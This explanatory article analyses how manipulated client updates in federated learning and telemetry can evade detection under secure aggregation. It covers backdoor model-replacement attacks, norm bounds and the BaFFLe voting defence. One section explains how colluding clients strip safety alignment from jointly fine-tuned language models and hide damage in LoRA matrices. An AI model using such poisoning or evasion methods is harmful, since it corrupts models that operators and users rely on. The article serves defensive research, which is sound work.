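# Detecting manipulated reports in federated learning and fleet telemetry when only aggregates can be checked

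## What secure aggregation hides, and why that makes manipulation hard to detect

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they are, on thousands of phones or inside separate hospitals. For example, the maker of a phone keyboard can train a model to predict the next word without collecting anyone's messages, because each phone trains on what its owner typed and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. In telemetry, an older and simpler practice, devices in use send measurements to a company or agency, such as how many times a browser crashed or how much charge a car battery still holds. The devices or institutions that contribute are the clients, and the party that collects and combines their contributions is the server.

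In both settings, server operators often promise not to look at any client's contribution by itself. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols, enforces this by revealing only the sum of the contributions to the server. This gives privacy to honest clients, but also to clients that send made-up numbers.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method together with its name. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often in several passes, and returns the result. The server then takes a weighted average:

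new model = Σ (n_k / n) × model_k

Here n_k is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total over all clients in the round. Equivalently, a client can return its update, which is the model it ended up with minus the model it received. The server then adds the average update to the old model before the next round.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, suggest that a plausible round might involve 10,000 participants out of ten million users. One model that McMahan and colleagues tested, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 parameters, so every update to it is a list of that many numbers. Honest updates differ a good deal because one person's photos or messages do not represent the population's. Such data is called "non-IID" in papers and "uneven data" here.

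In telemetry, each client sends a measurement once or at intervals, and the server adds the measurements up. The report may be a single number, and no model goes back to the clients. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey, treats this as the simple end of the same problem, in which the server computes some function of everybody's data, whether a training algorithm or a basic statistic. To look for manipulation, a server can run a trained model on test inputs, which it can't do with an average battery charge. It can instead compare the average with its history and plausible range, but a single parameter of a neural network has neither in any useful sense.

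### What a single update gives away

A device's model update can reveal private data even if the data never leave the device. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a common kind of keyboard model that has, for every word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter that training changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who sees a phone's update can therefore use its non-zero entries to list the words its owner typed recently. The sum of many updates shows only that somebody typed them.

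Recovering images takes more work. The general technique is gradient inversion, which reconstructs training examples from a gradient, the list of parameter changes computed from a batch of them. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, exploit networks whose first layer connects every input to every neuron and passes on only positive values. If just one image in the batch activates a given neuron, dividing the gradient of that neuron's weights by the gradient of its bias (a constant the neuron adds) yields the image exactly. The attacker then subtracts that image's share from the whole gradient, which leaves other neurons with a single active image, and repeats the step. A server that observed training without tampering with it recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128, each time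 from one update. According to the literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), gradient inversion now also extends to text and to leakage that builds up over several rounds.

By contrast, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which the server guesses an image, computes the update that guess would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the client's. It concludes that reconstructing images this way "appears improbable" for modern image classifiers and object detectors, even when the client trained on one image at a time. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the study excludes closed-form attacks such as the division above, and the image networks it tested do not begin with the kind of layer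 that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi need. It also excludes attackers who own a generative model of similar data. How much an update leaks therefore depends heavily on the model.

If an operator can't rule out that individual updates leak sensitive information, that is reason enough to hide them. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the locally trained weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project went no further. Sweden has since become more open to federated learning, provided the risks are assessed.

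### Masks that cancel in the sum

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues hides each client's contribution by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server computes the total. In an invented example with three clients, A holds 12, B holds 7 and C holds 20. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 128 becomes 28 and −1 becomes 99.

Each pair of clients first privately agrees on a random mask. A and B agree on 35, A and C on 81, and B and C on 58. In every pair, one client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

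| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +35 +81 | 28 |
| B | 7 | −35 +58 | 30 |
| C | 20 | −81 −58 | 81 |
| Sum | 39 | 0 | 139, which becomes 39 |

The server receives 28, 30 and 81, from which it can determine only the total, 39. B's message of 30 fits every value from 0 to 99 equally well, because some choice of masks would turn each of those values into 30.

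Now suppose C lies and enters 50 instead of 20. Its message becomes 11, which looks no more suspicious than 81 did, and the server computes a total of 69. Three honest clients with 23 each would have produced the same total. C can even enter 90, which on this clock equals −10. The total is then 9, less than the sum of A's and B's values. If the values were counts, a contribution of −10 would be absurd, yet no step of the protocol prevents it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the inability to enforce well-formed inputs among the limitations of secure aggregation. The protocols were not designed to enforce them. In all three threat models that Bonawitz and colleagues analyse, the users follow the protocol honestly and the server is the party under suspicion.

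In a working system, each entry of an update needs its own mask. Sending million-entry masks to every other client would use far too much bandwidth, so each pair agrees on a short seed and both sides expand it into the same long string of random-looking numbers. Phones also lose their connection, and if B disappears after the masks are in place, the masks that A and C shared with B no longer cancel. Each client therefore splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and distributes them among the other clients (secret sharing), so the clients that remain can supply enough pieces to rebuild the masks that did not cancel.

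That repair would let a server falsely declare B absent, collect the pieces and unmask B's value. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second mask that each client chooses alone. The remaining clients will help remove either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, but never both. With 1,024 clients and about a million entries per update, the protocol requires 1.73 times the traffic of sending the unmasked numbers. The server's workload is a bigger obstacle, since it grows with the square of the number of clients. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later variant called SecAgg+ reduces this growth to roughly N log N for N clients by having each client share masks with only a limited set of neighbours.

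The masks also have to be fresh in every round. In the toy example, if A keeps its masks while its value rises from 12 to 15, its message rises from 28 to 31, and anyone who holds both messages can calculate the change. *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning* (Zhang, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) found that MicroSecAgg, a protocol that reused masks to reduce traffic, exposed its users in this way. Fresh masks prevent this, but they also prevent an honest server from noticing that a client's latest contribution is out of line with its earlier ones.

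### Kinds of poisoning, and the two errors of a test

Poisoning means sending manipulated data, updates or reports to change the resulting model or statistic. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides it by where the attacker intervenes. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, then lets training run normally. In model poisoning, called update poisoning in the rest of this text, the attacker interferes with the training itself or edits the update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning because poisoned data always end up as a changed update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures, without proof, that well-chosen data could not produce every harmful update. Similarly, someone manipulating telemetry can warm a temperature sensor or rewrite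 the number it sends.

Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy or keeps training from converging, so the damage tends to be visible. A backdoor is harder to notice. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that works normally except that it labels cars with racing stripes as birds. Few test images show such cars, so measuring overall accuracy may not reveal the backdoor.

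If the server could see individual updates, it could discard odd ones or replace the average with a median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Secure aggregation prevents the first and makes the second harder, because finding an ordinary median involves sorting the individual values. Researchers have, however, approximated one kind of median by running secure aggregation several times in a loop. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, since the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to its sender. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) responds to this problem by having the server compare the sums of small random groups of clients.

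Any test the server runs can make two kinds of error. Its false alarm rate is the share of honest clients, groups or rounds that it flags as manipulated, and its missed detection rate is the share of manipulated ones that it passes as honest. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so neither is enough to judge a test by. For example, a test that flags everything has a missed detection rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100 per cent. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms, because training may take thousands of rounds. At a rate of 1 per cent, 5,000 honest rounds produce about 50 false alarms.

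### How a sum dilutes a manipulation

A short calculation, which none of these papers contains, gives an idea of how much evidence survives in a sum. Suppose that each client sends one number. The honest numbers vary independently around a mean that the server knows, with standard deviation s. The variances of independent numbers add up, so the sum of n of them has variance ns² and standard deviation s√n. Now m of the clients shift their numbers by D each. The sum moves by mD, and in units of its own standard deviation that is

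mD / (s√n)

Let D be 3s, a shift that would look suspicious in a number the server could see. The right-hand column below is for a test that raises an alarm when the sum is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its expected value. This test has a 5 per cent false alarm rate if the sum is normally distributed.

| Manipulated clients | Shift, in standard deviations of the sum | Missed detection rate |
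|---|---|---|
| 1, seen alone | 3 | 9% |
| 1 in a group of 10 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 91% |
| 10 in 100 | 3 | 9% |

With one manipulated client in 100, the alarm goes off 9 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when every client is honest. Smaller groups help less than the table suggests, because a server that checks ten groups of ten runs ten tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the round at 5 per cent, it must raise each threshold to about 2.57, and the manipulated group then passes 95 per cent of the time.

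Dilution weakens the attack as well as the evidence of it. One client in 100 that shifts its number by 3s moves the average by only 0.03s. To move the average by a, attackers have to move the sum by na, which is a√n/s of the sum's standard deviations, regardless of the number of attackers. With 100 clients, a manipulation that stays below one standard deviation of the sum moves the average by less than 0.1s, which is about how much the average varies by chance. So for a single statistic with a well-established mean, a manipulation too small for the test to detect does little harm.

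That reassurance depends on several assumptions, and the first to fail is that the server knows the honest mean. Without an expected value, the server can't detect manipulation from one sum, because a high honest mean would explain a high total just as well. It can use the previous round as a reference if it trusts that round, but the difference between two sums has twice the variance, so a shift of 3 standard deviations shrinks to 2.1. Adding up many rounds can help, since one manipulated client in every 100 over 100 rounds would move the grand total by 3 standard deviations, but only if the server knows what to expect in each round. In federated learning, the honest average keeps changing as the model learns.

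Uneven data make manipulation harder to detect in two ways. First, they increase s, and doubling s halves every shift in the table for the same D. Second, they make honest values less independent. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times, and phones typically take part only while charging. The clients in one round may therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the population. Even a correlation of 0.05 between honest values makes the variance of a sum of 100 almost six times as large. Ten manipulated clients then move the sum by 1.2 standard deviations instead of 3, and the missed detection rate rises from 9 to 66 per cent.

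The number of parameters is probably the biggest obstacle to detection. If the server tested each of the 1,663,370 entries in the summed update of the digit model at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a round with no manipulation would set off about 83,000 alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 per cent, the server needs a threshold of about 5.4 standard deviations. If ten clients in 100 each shift a single parameter by 3s, the server then misses the change 99 times out of 100.

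The server can instead test the length of the whole summed update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Random variation across so many entries already makes that length large. If the entries vary independently and to the same degree, the test catches a manipulation half the time only when the manipulation's length reaches about 55 standard deviations. If the server knew the attacker's direction, it could measure the sum along that direction alone and catch nine in ten manipulations of 3 standard deviations. But the attacker chooses the direction, and someone planting a backdoor will look for one that barely changes the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

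## How much damage a few clients can do: the dispute over backdoor attacks

A client that shifts its number by three standard deviations barely moves an average of 100 numbers, but plain averaging doesn't stop it from shifting the number by 300 standard deviations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this in their 2018 backdoor attack and concluded that one client, selected for a single round of training, can rewrite a shared model. Two replies followed, both with co-authors at Google, whose Gboard phone keyboard uses federated learning. The first found that capping the size of each update stops the attack. The second argued that attackers could not realistically control nearly as large a share of phones as the research literature assumes.

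### Replacing a model in one round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated two tasks. For the first, they divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, unevenly among 100 clients and trained an image classifier with ten clients in each round. The attacker wanted the classifier to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or stood in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had photos of such cars. The second task was to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does. Each of 83,293 Reddit users counted as one client, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Backdoor accuracy is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

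An attacker who only trains on doctored examples gains little, because averaging cancels most of the change and later rounds erase the rest. To get the whole change through, the attacker has to allow for the averaging. Let G be the current model and G + V the backdoored model that the attacker wants in its place. With n clients of equal weight and updates U₁ to Uₙ,

new model = G + (U₁ + … + Uₙ) / n

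Late in training, the honest updates point in different directions and largely cancel out. If the server scales each update down by a factor of n, an attacker who wants to add a change V to the current model G can therefore send nV, and the new model will be roughly G + V. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The factor was 100 in both of their tasks. In the word task, the server averaged updates from 100 clients per round. In the image task, it averaged updates from ten clients and applied a tenth of that average.

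The attacker's single round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoor accuracy then declined over the next 95 rounds, at a rate that depended on the backdoor. Even a fairly weak backdoor in the word task worked for more than 20 rounds. The green-car backdoor faded faster than the striped-wall one, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest clients' photos, so honest training overwrote it. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon vanished, but those planted when the model was almost fully trained tended to last.

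An attacker who controls several clients is selected to take part more often. In the word task, controlling eight of the 80,000 clients (0.01 per cent) was enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Attackers who poisoned only their training data needed far more clients, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000, in the results.

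Secure aggregation hides the attacker's own message, so the server cannot see that the update in it is 100 times too long. After the division by n, the server sees only a model that has moved by V, and the attacker can keep V small by looking for a backdoored model close to the current one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that inspection would not help much even if the server could see every update, because uneven data make honest clients' updates differ so widely that a careful attacker can stay within their range. In their word task, replacing the average with a median lowered ordinary accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent with no attacker present.

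### A cap on every update

The obvious remedy is a norm bound. If an update is longer than some limit M, the server shrinks it to length M and leaves its direction unchanged. One client can then move the average of n updates by at most M/n, and m clients working together by at most mM/n. The bound limits the effect of manipulated updates but doesn't detect them.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. If each update's length is capped at 3, one client can move the average by at most 3/30, or 0.1. Suppose the backdoored model lies 2 away from the current one (an invented distance). Without a bound, the attacker can reach it in one round by sending an update of length 60. With the bound, the attacker needs at least 20 updates, all in the same direction, even if the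 honest clients never move the model back. If the attacker is included only every tenth round, this takes about 200 rounds.

The backdoor in this experiment was meant to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. Sun and colleagues let an attacker take part in every round, equivalent to 3.3 per cent of all clients, or in every tenth round, equivalent to 0.33 per cent. Even without a bound on the length of updates, the attack worked much less well once the share fell below 1 per cent. With an attacker in every round, a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected accuracy on other digits. The small effect on accuracy is plausible, since in most rounds nine out of ten honest updates were shorter than 2 and so passed unchanged. A bound of 5 was too loose by itself, but it helped when the server also added a little random noise to the model.

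Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried the same combination of clipping and noise on their word task, with less reassuring results. With 1,000 clients in a round, some backdoors survived if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of those clients. Tighter bounds and stronger noise stopped the attack but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary words.

The difference may lie partly in the data. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* allows honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack, so their training repairs some of the damage. If the target is a rare phrase, honest clients may have no examples that would correct the backdoor. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment and extended it to text. For digits, a norm bound of 5 with added noise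 cut backdoor accuracy from about 88 per cent to 16. For Reddit comments, a bound of 10 left it between 60 and 70 per cent on three backdoors. The evidence that a norm bound is enough therefore comes mainly from digits and is weakest for the kind of task a phone keyboard performs.

Sun and colleagues expected more effective attacks, noting that an attacker could directly design the most harmful update of permitted length or plan across several rounds. An update's length is only a rough guide to the harm it does. In the word task, some backdoors required updates more than three times as long as others.

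Enforcing the limit on update size is the larger problem for a server that sees only sums. Shrinking an update requires measuring it, and under secure aggregation only the client can do that. A dishonest client will skip the step, so without proof of compliance the limit constrains only honest clients. Sun and colleagues left efficient enforcement as an open problem. Later protocols such as EIFFeL and ACORN address it by having each client prove that its hidden update is within the limit.

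### How many phones an attacker could control

Many attack papers assume that a large share of clients are attackers. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that earlier work on untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, assumed shares of 20 to 50 per cent. A quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1 per cent plausible for attackers who tamper with data, and at most 0.01 per cent for those who edit updates, since editing requires breaking into the device.

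Their argument is economic. Even 0.01 per cent of a billion is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at about $25 each. An attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but its operators must evade malware scanners and keep their code working with an app that changes often. People with those skills and that access could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably tamper with the server too. These limits are based on surveys and discussions among practitioners, not on a count of compromised phones. They also depend on the operator keeping out fake accounts.

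At these shares, untargeted attacks on plain averaging did limited damage in most of the experiments. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent with poisoned data and to 82.9 per cent with poisoned updates. The paper's figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent. In the introduction, accuracy falls by 2 points with poisoned data and 10 with poisoned updates, but in the results section it falls by 5 and 2. With a norm bound, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on all three datasets, even when 1 per cent of the clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this resilience to sampling. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, it selects a malicious client about once in 200 rounds.

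The figures for plain averaging understate the damage because each run is scored by the highest accuracy the model reached during training. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a single poisoned update can prevent all further learning under plain averaging, so a model that an attacker ruins halfway through may still score well. This scoring is fair if the operator notices the collapse in accuracy and returns to an earlier version of the model. But a backdoor causes no such collapse, and the paper did not test backdoors.

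A low share of attackers gives much less protection against a backdoor. The eight clients in the Reddit experiment were 0.01 per cent of the total, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker who edits updates. If the server does not limit the size of updates, an attacker needs to be selected only once to plant a backdoor. Sun and colleagues regard ten million users, with up to 1,000 per round, as realistic for phones. At 1,000 users per round, the server makes five million selections over 5,000 rounds, so an attacker with two phones can expect to be selected once.

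A norm bound changes this calculation. Attackers who hold a share a of the clients can then move the average by at most aM per round on average, no matter how many clients the server draws. At 0.01 per cent, that is a ten-thousandth of the longest permitted update. At 5 per cent it is a twentieth, and 50 colluding clients can all push the same way while the honest ones partly cancel each other out. The optimistic case needs both a low share and an enforced bound, and each side of the dispute chose assumptions that favour its conclusion:

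| Study | Share of attackers | Duration of the attack | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | One client in one round; 0.01% in the repeated word attack; 5% against clipping and noise | One turn can be enough | Uneven photos and real Reddit users; only the attacker has photos with the backdoor feature |
| Sun and colleagues | 3.3% or 0.33% | A turn every round or every tenth round | Real handwriting; honest clients can hold correct examples of the targeted digits |
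| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Up to 0.1% (data) or 0.01% (updates) | Data poisoned once before training; updates poisoned at every turn | Uneven benchmark data; the target is overall accuracy, so no rare input is at stake |

The economic argument is also weaker when the clients are organisations, because one dishonest member in a federation of ten hospitals makes up 10 per cent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in federations of this kind. They did not test poisoned updates there, because they think an attacker is unlikely to break into a bank or hospital and remain there, and members are unlikely to risk breaching their contracts.

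### When privacy noise covers for the attacker

Sun and colleagues used noise as a defence, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise can also help the attacker, depending on who adds it. They studied differentially private training, in which each client limits the influence of every training example and adds random noise to its update before sending it, so the update reveals little about any one example. The server sees each client's noisy update separately and tries to filter out the malicious ones.

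Li and colleagues showed that colluding clients in such a system can make each of their updates pass for an honest noisy one while the backdoor survives in the average. Attackers who just add the prescribed noise weaken their own backdoor, and those who leave it out send updates that stand out from the others. Across three image datasets and one of tweets, with six published defences, the colluding clients' backdoor worked on 90.3 per cent of the test inputs on average, compared with 57.5 per cent for attackers who followed the noise rule and 51.9 per cent for those who ignored it.

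Six of the 30 clients in each round were malicious. That is 20 per cent, or 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for edited updates. In a further test on two image datasets, with 10 per cent of clients malicious, the attack's success rate ranged from 81 to 98 per cent. With 5 per cent, the rate was lower and varied more between defences, partly because attackers were less often selected for the same round. None of the six defences is a norm bound alone, so the experiment doesn't directly test what Sun and colleagues proposed. But a bound that limits a lone attacker among 30 clients to shifting the average by M/30 lets six colluders shift it by up to M/5.

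The result depends on noise that the clients add. If only the server adds noise, after combining the updates, the attackers can't use client noise to disguise their updates. When Li and colleagues tried strong server noise as an additional countermeasure, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.9 to 42.5 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 88 to 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

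Attackers don't need this cover under secure aggregation, because all six defences inspect individual updates, which the server can't see. The finding matters most to an operator who is considering giving up secure aggregation so that the server can look for attackers, and relying on the clients' noise for privacy instead. That operator could lose the protocol's protection without gaining a dependable filter.

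Studies still assume widely different shares of attackers. Raj and colleagues complain in their 2026 survey that robustness studies also use different datasets, ways of dividing the data and attack settings, which makes defences hard to compare. A success rate of 90 per cent with 20 per cent attackers and a loss of 1 point with 1 per cent attackers can both be correct, but one result can't be used to predict the other.

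### Fine-tuning language models together

Recent work has moved from small classifiers to large language models. In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train an existing model on examples of instructions and good responses. They usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small addition. In a method called LoRA, this addition consists of pairs of narrow matrices whose products are added to the model's large ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a LoRA width of 8, each client sends about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

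*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes an attack in which malicious clients train as instructed, but on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and send the resulting updates unedited. Software can generate these examples without human effort. The combined model loses much of its safety alignment, the training that makes it refuse such requests. The server can hardly tell these clients from honest ones by comparing their models. A norm bound is unlikely to help much either, because the attack doesn't depend on oversized updates.

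*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of telling malicious clients from honest ones. It proposes a classifier that examines each client's LoRA update and filters out the malicious ones, and tests it with 20 to 50 per cent of clients malicious. Such a filter needs the individual updates that secure aggregation hides. Even a server with access to them can miss an attack. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that two LoRA matrices can each look harmless while their product, which nobody checks, damages the model.

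Honest clients can also train on poisoned data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses poisoned examples scattered through the clients' datasets, and proposes cleaning the data instead of filtering the updates. It notes that a client may be unable to do this well with its own data alone. If many organisations draw on the same contaminated public source, an attacker can reach a large share of them without breaking into any device, so the price of phones can't be used to estimate how likely such an attack is.

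*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* proposes a remedy that doesn't require the server to know which client sent what. After the federated training, the server uses a language model to generate examples of safe behaviour and fine-tunes the combined model on them. In the paper's experiments, this repaired the damage. The server needs only the finished model, so the remedy is compatible with secure aggregation. It also suits harms the server can anticipate, since anyone can write a list of dangerous requests and check whether the model refuses them. The server can't write such a list for a backdoor that responds to one phrase known only to the attacker.

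## BaFFLe: asking clients to test the combined model

A backdoor with a secret trigger can still have visible side effects. A model that has just learned to label some cars as birds may also have become worse at recognising ordinary cars. Detecting this requires labelled examples from the population the model serves, which the clients hold in federated learning. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a random group of clients test the combined model in every round and vote on whether to keep it. Because these clients test only the combined model, secure aggregation can still hide the individual updates.

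### One round, step by step

The server averages the updates as usual but treats the result as a candidate. It sends the candidate and the 21 most recently accepted models to randomly chosen validating clients (ten in the experiments). Each validating client runs all these models on its own labelled data and votes on whether the candidate looks poisoned. If the votes against it reach a set number, the quorum, the server discards the candidate and starts the next round from the last accepted model. The clients selected to train in one round first check the result of the previous round, which saves a round of messages. The server needs only the vote count, so secure aggregation could in principle hide the individual votes too.

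To reach its verdict, a client calculates two error rates for every class. For cars, the first is the share of all its examples that are cars the model misclassified, and the second is the share that are other things the model classified as cars. The client then subtracts the candidate's error rates from those of the last accepted model. With ten classes, this gives 20 differences that show how the latest update changed the model's mistakes.

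Suppose a client has 500 photos. The last accepted model misread four of the cars and the candidate misreads nine, so the first number for cars is 4/500 − 9/500 = −0.01. If the candidate also makes five fewer mistakes on ships, its overall accuracy is unchanged, but the client can still see the shift in the numbers for cars and ships.

The client calculates the same 20 numbers for each step between the older models, giving it 20 earlier changes for comparison. It measures how unusual the newest change is with the local outlier factor, a standard method that compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours. A factor near 1 means the point is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours, and a higher factor means it is more isolated. The client votes against the candidate if the candidate's factor exceeds the average factor of the last five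 accepted updates.

An average is a low threshold that many honest updates will exceed. The outlier factor also ignores direction, so a sudden improvement in one class looks as suspicious as a sudden decline. When Andreina and colleagues had the server run the test alone on its own data, the server flagged between 11 and 19 per cent of honest rounds on CIFAR-10.

Voting filters out most of these errors. If ten clients each wrongly flagged 14 per cent of honest models, and did so independently, five or more would flag the same honest model in less than 1 per cent of rounds. In the experiment closest to this case, the actual rate was 2.9 per cent. The difference may be chance, but the clients all judge the same model, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

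### What the experiments found

Andreina and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, among 3,550. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9, which makes the data uneven across clients (a smaller parameter would make them more uneven). Ten clients trained in each round, and a single attacker used the model replacement attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the attacker also used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall, and no validating client had photos of such cars. On FEMNIST, the attacker made the model mistake one whole class for another.

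In the main experiments, the model was almost fully trained before the first attack. With 20 earlier changes for comparison and a quorum of five, the clients caught every attack on both datasets. Their false alarm rate was at most 2.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, or 4.3 per cent if the server also voted, and zero on FEMNIST. FEMNIST was the easier test because the attack made the model confuse an entire class, which all the validating clients noticed.

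The results depend heavily on how far back the clients look. The ranges below cover three ways of dividing the data between clients and server, with only the clients voting:

| Earlier changes compared | CIFAR-10 false alarms | CIFAR-10 missed attacks | FEMNIST false alarms | FEMNIST missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

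Andreina and colleagues chose 20 because of these results. An operator can't tune the setting this way without knowing what the attacks will look like. With a setting of 10 on FEMNIST, the test would have raised no alarms and every attack would have succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a quorum of five to seven votes out of ten worked well, but above seven the clients missed more attacks.

The experiments were also small. Each setting had five runs with three attacks each, so a perfect score is based on at most 15 attacks. A test that misses 18 per cent of attacks would still catch all 15 about one time in 20.

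The clients need a history of clean models, but an attacker could strike before they start checking. To test this, Andreina and colleagues trained models from scratch and planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, before checking began. On CIFAR-10 these early backdoors disappeared almost at once, and on FEMNIST they faded more slowly. The clients began checking after about 500 rounds and missed only one of the later attacks. Checking sooner would slow training, because a model changes so much from round to round early on that honest updates set off alarms.

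### An attacker who knows the test

An attacker who knows how the test works can run it before sending an update. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Andreina and colleagues gave the attacker the full method and its settings. The attacker adjusted each poisoned update until the combined model passed the test on the attacker's own photos. Clients and server voting together still caught every attack. The clients alone missed 11 per cent in one of the three data divisions, and the server alone missed a third in two of them. These rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests only about nine attacks per setting. In the same series, the clients alone missed 11 per cent of the ordinary attacks in one division, although they had caught all of them in the main experiments.

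Andreina and colleagues attribute the good result to the attacker's lack of access to the photos of the ten clients who will vote. The attacker can make sure that the model behaves normally on one set of photos, but not on theirs. This protection is strongest when clients' data differ, even though such differences usually make manipulation harder to detect. It would be weaker against an attacker with a large and representative collection of photos.

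*CrowdGuard* (2022) reports a less favourable result and proposes a rival defence that lets clients inspect the individual models inside protected hardware. In its test of BaFFLe on CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained the poisoned model to look normal evaded the defence and reached a backdoor accuracy of 80 per cent. The model in that test was further from fully trained, which makes the comparison harder on BaFFLe. Most of the paper's other experiments assume that 45 per cent of the clients are malicious. If this one did too, dishonest votes alone could explain the failure.

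### Voters who lie

Malicious clients can vote to keep a poisoned model or to reject a clean one. Suppose that m of n validating clients lie. They must not be able to reject a clean model by themselves, so the quorum q has to be larger than m. The honest clients must be able to reject a poisoned model without them, so q can be at most n − m. Together,

m < q ≤ n − m

This is possible only if fewer than half of the validating clients lie. With five liars out of ten, a quorum of five would let them block every round, and a quorum of six would let them get every poisoned model accepted.

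Honest clients also make mistakes, especially if they have few examples of the affected class. Against the attacker who knew the test, up to half of the validating clients misjudged the model. Andreina and colleagues therefore estimate that the vote can tolerate at most three liars out of ten. Their estimate requires the honest clients who notice an attack to outnumber the liars, but it doesn't account for honest clients wrongly flagging clean models. With three liars the quorum has to be at least four, so the liars need only one mistaken client to reject a clean model. If each of the seven honest clients wrongly flags 14 per cent of clean models, the liars can block about 65 per cent of honest rounds. A stricter condition elsewhere in the paper does count such mistakes, and it allows only one liar if 40 per cent of honest clients are mistaken.

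The chance of so many liars ending up in one group depends on their share of all clients. If 10 per cent of clients are malicious, a random group of ten includes four or more of them in 1.3 per cent of rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a share of 0.01 per cent plausible for phones whose updates an attacker can edit. At that share, a group almost never includes four or more malicious clients, provided the operator keeps out fake accounts.

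### Fifty false alarms for every attack

A false alarm rate below 5 per cent sounds low, but its meaning depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that an attacker strikes in one round out of 1,000 and the clients catch every attack. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the 999 honest rounds produce about 50 false alarms for the one attack caught. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given alarm is genuine is

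P(attack | alarm) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

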